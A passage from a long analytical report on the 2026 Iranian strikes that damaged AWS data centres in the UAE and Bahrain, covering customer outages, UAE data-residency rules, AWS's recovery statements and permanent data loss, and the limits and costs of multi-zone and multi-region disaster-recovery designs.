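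SadaPay customers could still use their debit cards, withdraw money from cash machines and pay in shops. SadaPay did not explain why, but card companies often use a separate processor to approve purchases, so a card may work even when the app cannot display its balance. Alaan's cards had also kept working while its app was down.

SadaPay said that customers' money was safe and accounted for. Days earlier, users had reported wrong deductions and negative balances. The company blamed a temporary issue with a technology partner it did not name, so those errors may have been unrelated to AWS.

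On 27 March SadaPay emailed users that its app was fully working again (HUM News, *Bahrain strike disrupts AWS, SadaPay restores services after days-long outage*, 2026). The outage had lasted about three days. Crowdfund Insider's *SadaPay Restored After AWS Bahrain Outage* says it began on 25 March, but Dawn published the company's statement on 24 March. It is unclear how SadaPay recovered. It probably moved at least part of its service out of Bahrain, because conditions there were not improving that week. On 26 March MongoDB's customers in Bahrain lost the ability to change their clusters.

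### Waiting for the UAE region to recover

Securiti, which sells software for complying with privacy laws, ran a separate copy of its service in the UAE. It announced an outage of that copy at 14:11 UAE time (10:11 UTC) on 2 March, and said later that day that it would restore its services as soon as AWS recovered. It did not mention a spare copy in another region.

Securiti's customers use it to record, among other things, whether people have agreed to the use of their personal data. Without access to those records, a company may not know whether it is allowed to send someone a marketing email. Securiti's *Major Service Disruption* (2026) reported at 04:56 UTC on 6 March (08:56 in the UAE), almost four days after announcing the outage, that the company could reach the database of these records again. Securiti offered to help customers copy their records out of the country. On 17 March it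 was still waiting for AWS to restore the second zone fully, and was inviting customers to move permanently.

The notice also preserves updates that AWS had stopped publishing. AWS was urging customers to leave the UAE, but for several days the simplest way to do so, its usual tools for moving virtual servers, disks and databases, did not work properly. AWS acknowledged on 4 March that these tools were "currently impaired" and repeated this in the update that Securiti posted on 6 March.

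AWS suspended the automatic deletion of old snapshots where it could, to protect the copies customers already had. Many customers delete old snapshots automatically to save money. A clinic that kept each one for a week would have lost its last snapshot from before the strike by 8 March, perhaps without having been able to take a new one. MongoDB similarly let customers keep their UAE snapshots for longer.

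The fraud detection company fraud.net had a more complete failure. Its clients in the UAE could not run fraud checks or sign in to its website, and its staff could not reach the systems for managing the service. Two of its four search databases were still responding. In its incident notice, *UAE* (2026), fraud.net warned that the loss of two zones might have made its backups less durable. It began contacting clients to move them to another region, and on 4 March it was still working on a fix.

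The start of fraud.net's outage is hard to date. In the timeline the company published on 4 March, an entry marked 14:09 UTC on 1 March describes failures in several zones, but AWS did not lose the second zone until the next morning. The company must therefore have written at least part of that entry afterwards. Its clients may have had partial service on 1 March.

### Rules on keeping data in the country

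Manager could move its customers to Europe overnight, but a UAE bank would have needed permission to do the same. The Central Bank of the UAE requires banks and other financial companies covered by its consumer protection rules to keep consumer and transaction data in the country, according to The Paypers' *UAE bans messaging apps for banking services and data*. AWS has only one region in the UAE, so a copy in any other AWS region would be stored abroad.

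That left a bank using AWS with three ordinary choices for a backup: another zone in the same region, its own building, or another company's data centre in the UAE. The last two would have protected it against a failure of the AWS region, but they would have been within range of the same drones.

A 2021 circular sets further conditions for banks that outsource work to suppliers such as AWS. Chambers' *Customer Data Protection in the UAE Banking Sector* explains that these include controls on where the data are held and a guarantee that the bank has "unfettered access" to the data. A contractual guarantee could not provide that access while the zones had no power. Banks also need a statement of no objection from the central bank before they outsource important activities, which the law firm Pinsent Masons describes as an ongoing requirement.

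The central bank relaxed its position during the crisis. Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026), citing the trade magazine The Banker, reported on 10 March that the central bank had issued short-term no-objection certificates allowing banks to move some data to foreign data centres. Banking executives gave a similar account to Unlock Blockchain, a digital-asset news site, saying that the central bank was considering requests for recovery sites abroad one at a time and had not named any preferred countries. Some banks had asked for permission as a precaution, although the attacks had not directly affected their systems.

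Both reports describe temporary exceptions, though neither cites a published order and the executives were anonymous. The exceptions were of limited use to a bank already offline. Semafor's report came six days after ADCB had restored its app. A bank with no recovery site abroad would still have had to build one after receiving permission, then copy its data out of a region where AWS's own tools for doing so were impaired. The exceptions could have helped much sooner if a bank had already prepared a foreign site and needed only permission to use it.

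In April the central bank showed that the general rule still applied. It ordered banks to stop serving customers through WhatsApp and similar apps by 30 April, according to The Law Reporters' *UAE Bars Banks From Using WhatsApp For Financial Services, Customer Data Exchange* (2026). The reasons included fraud and concern that the apps might store customers' information outside the UAE. The order covered the kind of WhatsApp service on which Emirates NBD had reported delays in March.

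The central bank and the cloud provider Core42 have also launched a "sovereign financial cloud", meant to keep the data of the companies the bank licenses under UAE control. Pinsent Masons expects it to make those companies reconsider their existing cloud arrangements. The cloud is also designed for resilience, but keeping data under UAE control does not require the same kind of backup as surviving a missile attack.

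Bahrain does not appear to have made a comparable exception early in the war. Semafor reported that Gulf states usually have strict rules on keeping customer data in the country, and that only the UAE had loosened them by 10 March. Bahrain still had two working zones then. Its regulators had a stronger reason to act after 23 March, but Semafor's report predates that. The rules evidently did not require every company to keep its data in Bahrain, since Manager moved its customers to Europe without mentioning any legal obstacle. SadaPay served customers in Pakistan, so its data were already outside its home country.

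Government bodies, unlike banks, could not rely on the UAE certificates, which came from the central bank. The central bank supervises financial companies and cannot release a ministry or public hospital from the rules that apply to it. AWS told all its customers to choose a new region that met their legal requirements, and left them to work out what those were. A public hospital that could not get permission quickly would have had to keep its records in the UAE while AWS was telling it to move them elsewhere.

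Residency rules do not explain all the failures, however. Christian points out that the damage also affected companies not bound by such rules. Some of them could have had a backup abroad if they had planned and paid for it.

### Eight customers compared

The table includes only companies that described their own outages. "None reported" means the company did not announce a loss, which is weaker evidence than a statement that it had checked and found none.

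| Customer | Data and spare systems before the failure | What failed | How long | What it lost | How it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong | Middle East service in the UAE; other regions available | Control plane; customers' gateways kept running | About 15 hours on 2 March; indefinitely from 2 April | None reported | Moved to Bahrain, then told customers to use other regions |
| Manager | Service in Bahrain; backup in another region | Accounting service | About a day from 23 March | About 20 hours of entries | Restored the backup in Europe; users re-entered the rest |
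| SadaPay | Service in Bahrain; spare systems not disclosed | Whole app; cards kept working | About three days from 24 March | None reported; customers' money safe | Not disclosed |
| Securiti | UAE service; no spare mentioned | Whole UAE service | Still affected after 15 days | None reported | Waited for AWS; reached its consent database by 6 March |
| fraud.net | UAE service; no working spare | Fraud checks and sign-in | Until at least 4 March | None reported; backups possibly less durable | Offered clients a move to another region |
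| EnterpriseAM | Website on AWS; some data on its own computers | Website | Back by about 4 March | Missing data, which staff restored by hand | Moved to another AWS location |
| Alaan | Apps dependent on AWS in the UAE; spare systems not disclosed | Apps and receipt submission; cards kept working | Back by about 4 March | None reported | Not disclosed |
| ADCB | Not disclosed | Mobile app and contact centre | 48 hours from 2 March | None; the bank said data were not compromised | Not disclosed |

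## Recovery estimates, permanent data loss and the state of both regions since April

On the afternoon of 1 March, AWS expected to restore power to the first UAE zone within hours. On 15 September it announced that it could not restore what customers had kept only in that zone, or anything they had kept only in Bahrain. Its estimates grew as follows:

| Date (2026) | Days since the first strike | Region | AWS's estimate |
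|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | UAE | Several hours |
| 2 March, morning (UTC) | 1 | Both | "Many hours" |
| 2 March, afternoon (UTC) | 1 | Both | At least a day |
| 3 March | 2 | Both | "Prolonged", with no figure |
| Reported 3 April | 33 | Both | No timeline (internal memo) |
| 30 April | 60 | Both | Several months |
| 15 September | 198 | UAE | No recovery of data held only in the first zone; news on restoring services "in the coming months" |
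| 15 September | 198 | Bahrain | No recovery of data held only in the region; next update in early 2027 |

In the first two days AWS mostly estimated when power and connectivity would return, while on 30 April it estimated when each region would return to normal operations. Neither estimate indicated whether customers would get their data back, because a building can regain power while the disks inside it are ruined. AWS wrote on 2 March that it would need to assess the health of the data, but it did not say how likely a loss was.

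AWS's estimate of "at least a day" also set no upper limit, so it would have been correct however long the repairs took. Suppose the clinic in Dubai had chosen to work on paper for a day or two rather than restore its midnight snapshot and lose the day's bookings. The estimate might have seemed to fit that plan, even though the repairs could have taken longer.

AWS probably made its early estimates in good faith. On 1 March it was waiting for permission to turn the power back on, and it could not have known that a second zone would fail the next morning. But AWS stopped posting publicly on 3 March, and customers then had no public estimate for 58 days.

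### From public posts to private notices

AWS published 12 posts about Bahrain in less than 35 hours, usually saying when the next would come, and then two in the following six and a half months. Sentivel preserves AWS's explanation: "With the immediate phase of this event now better understood", it was moving to "a more targeted communication model". Affected customers would get updates through the AWS Personal Health Dashboard, which they have to sign in to read.

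There is a reasonable case for private notices, because the clinic cannot learn from a public post about S3 errors whether its own disk is readable, but a private notice can list the affected resources in its account. The last public posts of 3 March had also become repetitive. Security may have been another consideration, since public updates on which sites were damaged and which were recovering could have helped Iran choose its next target, though AWS did not give that as a reason.

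EnterpriseAM, the news site that had lost its own website in the outage, complained that AWS had spent the first 24 hours talking only of "objects" that had caused "sparks and fire", and had then stopped updating its estimate. AWS had in fact taken nearly 36 hours to mention drones. EnterpriseAM took the move to private notices as a sign that Amazon did not want to say much about the incident.

The dashboard was especially important because Amazon had declined to answer questions or provide information outside its status system, The Stack reported in early March. Once the public posts stopped, outsiders had to rely on brief statements to the press, such as the one about Bahrain that The Jerusalem Post carried on 23 March.

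Private notices also failed to reach many people who depended on AWS. A shop that used accounting software hosted in Bahrain was a customer of the software company, not of AWS, so it learned only what that company chose to pass on. Some companies, such as Securiti, passed on a good deal. A company with servers in another AWS region would have received nothing, even if it was deciding whether to keep its backups in the Gulf.

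### The internal memo

The best public evidence of what AWS expected during those 58 days is the internal memo that Kantrowitz reported on 3 April. In it, AWS described one zone in each region as "hard down", said it expected these zones to be "unavailable for an extended period", and said it had no timeline for returning either region to normal.

AWS's public dashboard still showed the posts of 3 March when Kantrowitz published the memo. AWS may have given customers the same assessment privately, so it was not necessarily hiding it from them. But it did not post an estimate on the dashboard until 30 April, almost four weeks after the article.

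In early March, AWS described two zones in the UAE as significantly impaired, and both had lost power. By the time of the memo, one was still down but another was "impaired but functioning". Kantrowitz does not give the zones' codes, but the functioning one was probably mec1-az3. On 17 March, Securiti wrote that it was waiting for AWS to restore that zone fully, which suggests that AWS had already restored part of it. If so, at least some of the equipment in mec1-az3 had survived.

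### "Several months"

AWS's posts of 30 April gave the same recovery estimate for both regions but described their condition differently. The UAE region was "currently unable to reliably support customer applications", although some customers' systems still worked normally. AWS told customers there to move everything they could still reach and restore the rest from backups in other regions. It described the Bahrain region as unavailable and told customers there to restore from remote backups, since they could no longer copy anything out.

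Some news reports blurred this difference. The Times of Israel's *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions damaged in Iran war* reported that both regions could not support customers' applications. A clinic with a working server in mec1-az1 might have concluded that it was too late to copy its data, even though AWS was urging it to do so as soon as possible.

An Amazon spokesperson confirmed that the posts concerned the damage from March, Arab News reported in *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. Reuters also asked whether drones had hit the buildings or landed nearby but did not get an immediate answer, according to The Times of Israel. AWS had answered that question for the early March strikes, but not for the later ones in Bahrain.

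AWS did not warn in its April posts that the data might be permanently lost. It wrote that it was working to "restore normal operations", which could have given customers hope that their files would come back with the region. It was safer to assume they would not, since AWS also told customers to restore inaccessible resources from backups and not to wait for the originals, which customers without a backup could not do.

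### A reported missile strike in July

Another attack may have damaged the Bahrain site during the recovery. On 21 July, *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (Morales, 2026) reported a claim by Iranian state media that missiles had destroyed the AWS data centre there. Iran described the attack as a response to alleged US strikes on a nuclear plant under construction. The two sides had agreed to a ceasefire weeks earlier.

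The claim should be treated with caution because the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps had already said in April that it had destroyed an Amazon data centre in Bahrain. Unless the two claims concern different buildings, at least one of them was exaggerated. A strike in July would not have caused a new outage, because the region had been unavailable since April and, as Morales notes, Amazon had already moved its operations out.

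If missiles hit the damaged buildings in July, they may have destroyed files that AWS could otherwise have recovered. At the end of April AWS was planning to restore the region, and some disks in those buildings may have been readable. AWS's September post mentions the March and April damage but no later attack, so it is unclear whether the data were already unrecoverable in the spring.

### The statements of 15 September

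AWS had posted separate statements on the two regions by 12:05 UTC, when Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) appeared. In both, AWS said that after "a thorough assessment" it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data hosted exclusively" in the affected location. The UAE statement covered mec1-az2, the first zone to fail, and the Bahrain statement covered the whole region.

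| | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| What AWS cannot restore | Resources and data held only in mec1-az2 | Resources and data held only in the region |
| Continuing recovery work | Regional resources, and zonal resources in mec1-az1 and mec1-az3 | None mentioned |
| Customers who had left | "Most" had re-established their operations in other regions | "Most" had moved before the region became unavailable |
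| Equipment | AWS is replacing it | No replacement mentioned |
| Next update | "In the coming months" | Early 2027 |

AWS gave a fuller explanation in its Bahrain statement, writing that the damage extended over several zones and "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". It said it had assessed all the affected infrastructure and "exhausted every option" for restoring what customers had not moved. It had helped the remaining customers to restart elsewhere from backups, or to find other ways to cope without their data. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, applies AWS's words about backups and "alternative solutions" to most customers in both regions, but AWS used them only for the remaining customers in Bahrain.

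AWS said it was unable to restore access to the data, but did not say the data had been destroyed. Fire, water or an explosion may have ruined the disks, too few disks may have survived to rebuild the files, or the buildings may have been too dangerous to enter. In each case customers cannot get their files, but a hospital with patient records on those disks also needs to know whether the records still exist and who is guarding them. AWS's public statements do not cover this.

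Some reports described the announcement as being about buildings, including Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026), an AFP story that said AWS could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE. AWS's own statements were about resources and data. A zone can reopen with new servers even if its old data is lost, and AWS says it is replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE. If the clinic returned to mec1-az2 after such a reopening, it would have to bring its own data.

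### What "hosted exclusively" covers

Data were "hosted exclusively" in a place if no usable copy existed anywhere else. The effect depended on the type of resource and on the region:

| Location of the only copies | Position after 15 September |
|---|---|
| A virtual disk in the first UAE zone | Not recoverable |
| A virtual disk in the second or third UAE zone | AWS still working on affected resources |
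| S3 files in the UAE, stored across its zones | AWS still working on affected resources |
| A virtual disk in any Bahrain zone | Not recoverable |
| S3 files in Bahrain, stored across its zones | Not recoverable |
| Snapshots in Bahrain that the customer never copied abroad | Not recoverable |

A customer with a backup could still lose data added after the backup was made. If the clinic in Dubai had copied its database to Frankfurt at midnight, it would have kept everything up to then but lost the bookings it took between midnight and the strike at 16:30, which existed only on the disk in mec1-az2. Manager's users in Bahrain lost data in the same way.

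Recovery was less certain if the clinic had a midnight snapshot in the UAE but no copy abroad. AWS keeps snapshots at the regional level, so this one was not stored only in the first zone. The clinic could restore it if AWS had recovered the snapshot service and the snapshot was intact. A clinic in Manama with the same arrangement lost both its disk and its snapshot because both were in Bahrain.

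AWS's statement leaves the recovery of S3 files in the UAE uncertain. In the earlier nine-fragment example, which may not match S3's real design, each zone held three fragments of a scan and rebuilding it took five. If the fragments in mec1-az2 are gone, AWS needs five of the six in mec1-az1 and mec1-az3, including at least two from each, so the scan's recovery now depends on the disks in the second zone.

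The memo's description of an impaired but functioning zone is encouraging because it suggests that at least part of mec1-az3 was working by early April. But AWS has not publicly confirmed that customers can read all their older S3 files. Its last detailed post about S3, on 3 March, still reported errors. In September it wrote only that it was continuing to recover regional resources, without naming S3 or saying how much it had restored.

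### Why is the third UAE zone now listed as affected?

In early March AWS wrote that mec1-az1 "continues to operate normally", except for some services that depended on the other two zones. But in its September statement, AWS listed mec1-az1 among the "affected Availability Zones" and said it was still working to recover zonal resources there. AWS did not explain the change.

If the third zone's status changed, it seems to have done so after early April. On 1 April MongoDB still reported two impaired zones in the UAE, and the memo described one zone as down and another as impaired, which left a third in better condition. On 30 April AWS described the whole region as unreliable but did not give the status of each zone.

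A later strike could have damaged mec1-az1. Kantrowitz wrote that Amazon's UAE facilities had been hit multiple times by early April, but he did not link any of the hits to this zone, and AWS has never reported one there. Months of heavy use with too little spare capacity could also have caused failures. AWS had told its staff not to expect normal redundancy, so a broken server or disk may have been harder to replace than usual.

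AWS may have been using "affected" more broadly than before, to include servers in mec1-az1 that were running and undamaged but couldn't function because a regional service they needed was failing. This reading fits the March and April posts well, but it fits the September wording less well because AWS distinguished regional resources from the zonal resources it was trying to recover in mec1-az1. That distinction suggests some servers or disks in the zone were themselves unavailable, for whatever reason. Customers whose systems still worked there had no assurance that they would keep working, and AWS had been telling them to leave since March.

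### Billing, write-downs and insurance

On 30 April AWS announced that it had suspended "relevant billing operations" in both regions while it restored normal service. It had already waived charges for March. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) put those charges at around $150 million without saying who made the estimate. Suspending billing might only postpone charges, but Tech Newsday took this to mean that customers would not have to pay for the recovery period.

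This gave customers a financial incentive to ignore AWS's advice to move. A clinic whose server in the UAE still worked could keep using it without being billed, but would normally have to pay for a new server in Europe and for transferring its data between regions. AWS did not say in its public posts whether it waived the transfer fees or refunded customers who had paid in advance for servers in the Gulf.

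AWS's revenue in the second quarter was $42.2 billion, according to Haranas, or roughly $460 million a day, so the $150 million in waived charges equalled about eight hours of revenue. If $150 million was a normal month's billing for the two regions, they brought in about 1% of AWS's total. The lasting loss may be smaller, because customers who moved to AWS regions in Europe or Asia are presumably paying for service there.

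The outages did not visibly slow AWS's business. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS grew 28% in the first quarter, its fastest growth in 15 quarters. In the second quarter, when both regions were impaired or unavailable, AWS's operating income rose to $16.6 billion from $10.2 billion a year earlier (Amazon, 2026).

AWS has not said in its public posts how much the buildings and equipment cost. When a company's equipment is destroyed, it normally records a write-down, which reduces the value of the equipment in its accounts. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its financial report for January to March, has no separate line for damage in the Gulf. A write-down could be part of a larger total, such as the $29.6 billion that Amazon spent on technology and infrastructure that quarter. The company's property and equipment were worth $397.5 billion at the end of March, so even $1 billion of damage would have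 been about 0.25% of that value.

That report covers the period up to 31 March, before the Bahrain region became unavailable and long before AWS gave up on restoring the data there. Any write-down for the later damage would belong in a later quarter's accounts.

There is little evidence on insurance. Rallies' *AWS Data Centers Hit by $150M Loss*, an item on an investment website, describes the $150 million as an uninsured loss and notes that standard policies exclude war damage. But the $150 million was for charges AWS waived, not repairs, so it does not show who is paying for the buildings. Companies can sometimes buy separate war cover, and Amazon has not said whether it had any. Its quarterly report mentions "self-insurance liabilities", meaning it bears some of its own losses, but does not connect these to data centres.

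Amazon can probably afford to rebuild. Haranas reports that Amazon plans to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly on infrastructure, and that one new data centre campus in Louisiana will cost $6 billion. Getting the equipment may be harder than paying for it. VectorShift reports that Amazon's managers mentioned higher prices for memory and storage drives during their second-quarter earnings call, and Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner company, told Haranas that computing capacity was scarce.

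### Both regions at the end of 2026

Sentivel's copy of the dashboard from 18 November, 262 days after the first strike, still showed major outages in both regions. The latest posts on either region were the September statements. AWS had not yet published the UAE update it had promised for the coming months, and its Bahrain update was not due until early 2027.

The prospects for the UAE look somewhat better. AWS is replacing equipment there and still trying to recover data in two zones and in the regional services. In September, Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* cited the Wall Street Journal in reporting that repairs were under way in both countries, and said Amazon had given no completion date. AWS's own statements mention replacing equipment only in the UAE. For Bahrain, AWS promised to support its customers "in the long term" and to keep working with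 the authorities. It did not commit to reopening the region, and the promised date is only for an update.

Further attacks could delay either project. Markovic wrote in September that the situation was still escalating and that AWS's data centres in the Middle East were unlikely to be spared. AWS would take a considerable risk by installing new servers at sites Iran has already hit, but it has not said whether it plans to reuse the buildings.

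AWS has also not published how many customers lost data or how much they lost. "Most" customers in each region had moved or restarted elsewhere, but that could mean 51% or 99%. AWS has not said how much of the lost data came from customers who had followed its advice to use several zones. In Bahrain, following that advice made no difference. A clinic that had spread its files over all three zones but kept no copy elsewhere lost them, as did a clinic with a single disk.

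## Whether multi-zone designs can survive a regional attack

Running a system in several zones can keep it available after a failure and preserve a copy of its data. In the Gulf, customers who did this mostly stayed online after losing one zone but not after losing two. Whether they kept their data depended on where the only copies were stored and, in Bahrain, on what they did in the weeks between the two failures.

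### One zone, two zones and a whole region

| Failure | Could customers keep working? | Could they keep their data? |
|---|---|---|
| First UAE zone, 1 March | Mostly, if they already had servers and current data in other zones | S3 files stayed readable; data held only in this zone are unrecoverable |
| Second UAE zone, 2 March | Servers in the third zone kept running, but S3, DynamoDB and many other services failed | Many older S3 files became unreadable; AWS is still trying to recover regional data |
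| Bahrain, March to April | Mostly, until a second zone had problems in late March; not at all once the region failed in April | Only if they had a copy outside Bahrain |

AWS had planned for the loss of a single zone, and its design mostly worked when the first UAE zone failed. S3 needed no repair. The worst problem for well-prepared customers was with the network controls, which prevented some of them from directing users to a working server for up to 13.5 hours.

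When the second UAE zone failed, regional services stopped because they need more than one zone to work. Customers who could not read a file could not tell whether AWS had lost it or only lost access to it, and AWS has still not said publicly which happened to many of the files.

In Bahrain, using several zones mainly gave customers more time to move their data. A clinic with its only disk in the first zone lost access to it on 2 March. A clinic with copies in the other two zones could keep seeing patients and had about a month to send its records abroad before it lost those copies too, although sending them may have become harder after the second zone developed problems on 23 March.

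Availability figures do not measure this kind of loss. AWS distinguishes availability, an average over a period, from disaster recovery, which concerns a single event. If the clinic's system is down for two days in ten years, its availability is about 99.95%, whether the system comes back with all its records or none.

### Why an attack makes several failures likely

The usual case for using several zones assumes that one zone's failure does not make another's more likely. If each of three zones has a 0.1% chance of failing in any year, the chance that two particular zones both fail that year is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of losing two or more zones is about three in a million.

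If there is also a 1% yearly chance of an attack on the region, and the attacker has an even chance of hitting each zone, the yearly chance of losing two or more zones to an attack is half of 1%, or 0.5%. It is half because the attacker hits at least two zones in four of the eight equally likely combinations of hits and misses. That is once in 200 years on average, compared with once in about 330,000 years for accidents.

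| Illustrative yearly chance | Accidents only | Accidents and attacks |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of the three zones fail | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| All three zones fail | 0.0000001% | 0.13% |
| If one particular zone fails, at least one other fails too | 0.2% | 63% |

As the last row shows, zone failures are independent if accidents are the only risk, so losing one zone does not make losing another more likely. If attacks are also possible, a zone's failure was quite likely caused by an attack, and an attacker who has hit one zone has a 75% chance of hitting at least one of the other two. On the evening of 1 March, customers in the UAE needed to know which case applied to them, but AWS had told them only that "objects" had struck a building.

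The chance of an attack is unknown and varies greatly by place and time. An estimate of 1% a year would have been far too low for the Gulf by the end of February 2026, when the war was under way, and may be far too high for a peaceful region. But in this example, attacks cause as many double failures as accidents even if the yearly chance of an attack is only six in a million.

An attacker who chooses targets can improve on even odds by identifying one company's buildings, finding out which are still working and attacking those again. If the attacker makes two attempts on each zone, each with a 50% chance of hitting it, there is a 75% chance of hitting any given zone and an 84% chance of hitting at least two of the three.

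Adding zones would not necessarily help against an attack. Suppose a region has five zones and can keep working after losing any two. If only accidents cause failures, the chance of losing three or more is about one in 100 million, roughly 300 times lower than the three-zone region's chance of losing two. In an attack with an even chance of hitting each zone, the chance of losing three or more out of five is still one half. More zones help only if the attacker runs out of weapons or cannot find every zone.

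Accidents are not completely independent either, so three in a million is optimistic. On 20 and 21 October 2025, AWS had a major outage without any physical damage to its zones. theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm, attributed it to systems that several zones shared, including the control plane and DNS, and concluded that even a very good multi-zone design does not protect against such a failure. AWS can correct a software fault and use the same disks again, but a fire or an explosion may leave the disks unusable.

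### Did AWS oversell its zones?

AWS attributed the loss in Bahrain to damage that "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". This is consistent with its earlier statement that S3 is designed to survive the loss of one zone. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* concludes that customers who want protection against losing several zones need a copy of their data, or a running system, outside the region.

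Some engineers think zones were never meant to protect against war. According to *War in Iran Damages Multiple AWS Data Centers, Challenging Multi-AZ Assumptions*, zones were spaced apart to protect against natural disasters, and no military conflict had ever tested that spacing. Practitioners used to joke that only a meteor could take out an entire region.

Critics answer that cloud companies sold zones as more than that. In *Data Lost in the Cloud*, a blog post for database professionals, way0utwest (2026) complains that the large providers market "zones" and "redundancy" but do nothing to protect customers' data from a catastrophe. In *AWS Knocked Offline by Trump War With Iran*, flyingpenguin argues that the sales pitch never included the physical danger of building in the Gulf.

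AWS's detailed documentation contradicts the strongest version of this criticism, which is that providers do nothing. Its disaster recovery guide has a chapter called "High availability is not disaster recovery". In the guide, AWS asks customers to consider disasters that affect a region, a country or a whole continent, and describes how to keep working if a "massive disaster" makes a region unusable. In its paper on isolating faults, AWS also warns that data in one region do not exist in any other unless the customer copies them there. AWS sold several tools for copying data between regions, but left it to customers to turn the copying on and pay for it.

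But AWS did not mention war in any of these passages. The disaster recovery guide includes "human actions" among the causes of disasters, but its examples are configuration mistakes and unauthorised access to computers.

AWS was more reassuring elsewhere. The same guide said that most common disasters should affect only one zone, so using several "may already meet much of your risk mitigation needs". AWS's *Achieve redundancy using multiple Availability Zones* recommends several zones for "disaster resilience" and says they are 100 km apart, though AWS's more detailed documentation gives 100 km as the maximum. AWS's *Resilience in Amazon EC2* says customers can build applications that switch between zones "without interruption". That may be true of an application with a load balancer and running servers in every zone, but on 1 March some customers with a spare server could not use it for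 hours.

Customers could also have misread AWS's older promise, quoted by the technology blog MaisonBisson, that S3 would survive the loss of data in "two facilities". They could have taken "facilities" to mean zones. AWS's current wording, which refers to the loss of one zone, is much clearer.

The criticism is strongest for customers who must keep their data in a country with only one AWS region. AWS's *REL13-BP02 Use defined recovery strategies to meet the recovery objectives* tells these customers that a multi-region plan will not suit them and that using several zones provides "good protection against most disasters". Most disasters are small, but a hospital in Dubai that followed this advice had no protection against a large one. The document does not suggest keeping another copy of the data in the customer's own building or with another provider.

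eeNews Europe's main lesson from the first strike, published before AWS had confirmed that drones were involved, was that an application in only one zone goes down completely when that zone fails. Using several zones was good advice for an incident like that of 1 March, but a day later customers who had already done so were losing access to S3 and DynamoDB.

AWS's technical documents accurately described the limits of its zones, and a customer who read them closely would have kept a copy in another region. But those who read only the shorter pages could reasonably have believed that three zones were a sufficient disaster plan.

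### Keeping copies in another region

AWS describes four ways of using another region to recover from a disaster. The figures below come from *REL13-BP02* and AWS's *Defining your DR strategy*, which gives somewhat longer recovery points for two of the options. They apply when the customer has prepared and tested the plan.

| Arrangement | Recovery point | Recovery time | Relative cost | Main limit |
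|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups abroad | Hours, or about 5 minutes with continuous backup | Up to 24 hours | Low | The customer has to rebuild the system during the emergency |
| Continuous copying, with most servers off ("pilot light") | Minutes to tens of minutes | Tens of minutes | Medium | The customer still has to start servers |
| A small running copy ("warm standby") | Seconds to minutes | Minutes | High | The copy has to grow to handle all the traffic |
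| The full system running in two regions ("active-active") | Near zero | Near zero | Highest | Both regions may change the same record at once |

Backups abroad give the largest improvement for the money because they can turn a permanent loss into a temporary one. With a nightly copy in Frankfurt, the clinic in Dubai would lose at most about a day of bookings, when it could otherwise lose every booking it has ever taken. Manager's recovery from Bahrain, with about 20 hours of lost entries and a day of downtime, was close to AWS's figures for this option.

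AWS also advises customers to back up their programs and settings as well as their data, and to keep the design of the whole system in files that software can use to rebuild it. Otherwise, the clinic's staff may have a complete copy of the database in Frankfurt but spend days working out how the appointment system was connected to it.

With continuous copying, the clinic would probably lose only the last few minutes of bookings. A pilot light keeps the database running abroad but leaves the other servers off until the customer needs them. AWS also sells Elastic Disaster Recovery, which continuously copies whole servers to another region. AWS says it can reduce the recovery point to less than a second and the recovery time to minutes. However, this service was among those affected in the UAE in March, so customers had to set it up before the attack to be sure of using it.

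Continuous copying depends on the network between the two regions. If an attack cuts the connection but leaves the clinic running, the copy in Frankfurt falls further behind with every booking. Kahn reported in March that 17 submarine cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. At the time, Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, which is also a cable route, and the Houthi armed group in Yemen was renewing its threats in the Red Sea. The clinic should therefore monitor how far behind its copy is, as well as whether copying is turned on.

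A continuous copy can also replicate mistakes. If a faulty program overwrites every patient's phone number, the error may reach the copy in Frankfurt a second later. AWS therefore recommends also keeping backups from earlier points in time.

Running the full system in two regions nearly eliminates the delay, but it brings back the problem of conflicting changes. Suppose a patient in Dubai and another in Abu Dhabi book the same 9:00 appointment through different regions at the same moment. Each region may accept its booking before it receives the record of the other. The clinic can avoid this by sending all changes to one region, but if that region fails, the clinic has to switch to the other before it can take bookings again. AWS calls running the full system in two regions the most complex of the four options to operate and recommends it only to customers whose business requires it.

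### What the extra protection costs

The Uptime Institute, a data centre research organisation, modelled the cost of several such designs using AWS prices. *Cloud services can be made more resilient but at a premium* (2022) reports the monthly costs for a simple website:

| Design | Cost per month | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| One server, no protection | $217 | None |
| Two servers in one zone | $311 | 43% |
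| Two servers in two zones | $311 | 43% |
| Two servers in each of two regions | $458 | 111% |

Placing the second server in another zone cost nothing extra in this model, so a customer who needs two servers has little reason to keep them together, even though two zones may not survive a war. Two fully running regions cost more than twice as much as the unprotected website. A backup region to switch to in an emergency is cheaper. Rogers, in *Public Cloud Costs Versus Resiliency*, finds that protection across zones raises the cost by 45%, and that a backup region adds only five percentage points more.

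The model uses 2022 prices and covers only a stateless application, meaning one that does not need to remember anything between requests. The clinic would also have to pay to store its scans in a second region and to send them there, so its bill could rise by much more than in the model.

A cheap backup region may be slow to take over. Rogers warns in *How Resiliency Drives Cloud Carbon Emissions* that recovery can take a long time and that servers may not be available. After an attack, many customers from the damaged region may look for replacement servers in the same few regions. AWS recommends reserving capacity, which makes the backup region more dependable but more expensive.

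Compensation from the provider is a poor substitute for staying online. In the Uptime Institute's model, a customer with two servers in two zones would receive 44% of a month's bill, or about $137, for an outage of more than a day and a half, regardless of the customer's losses.

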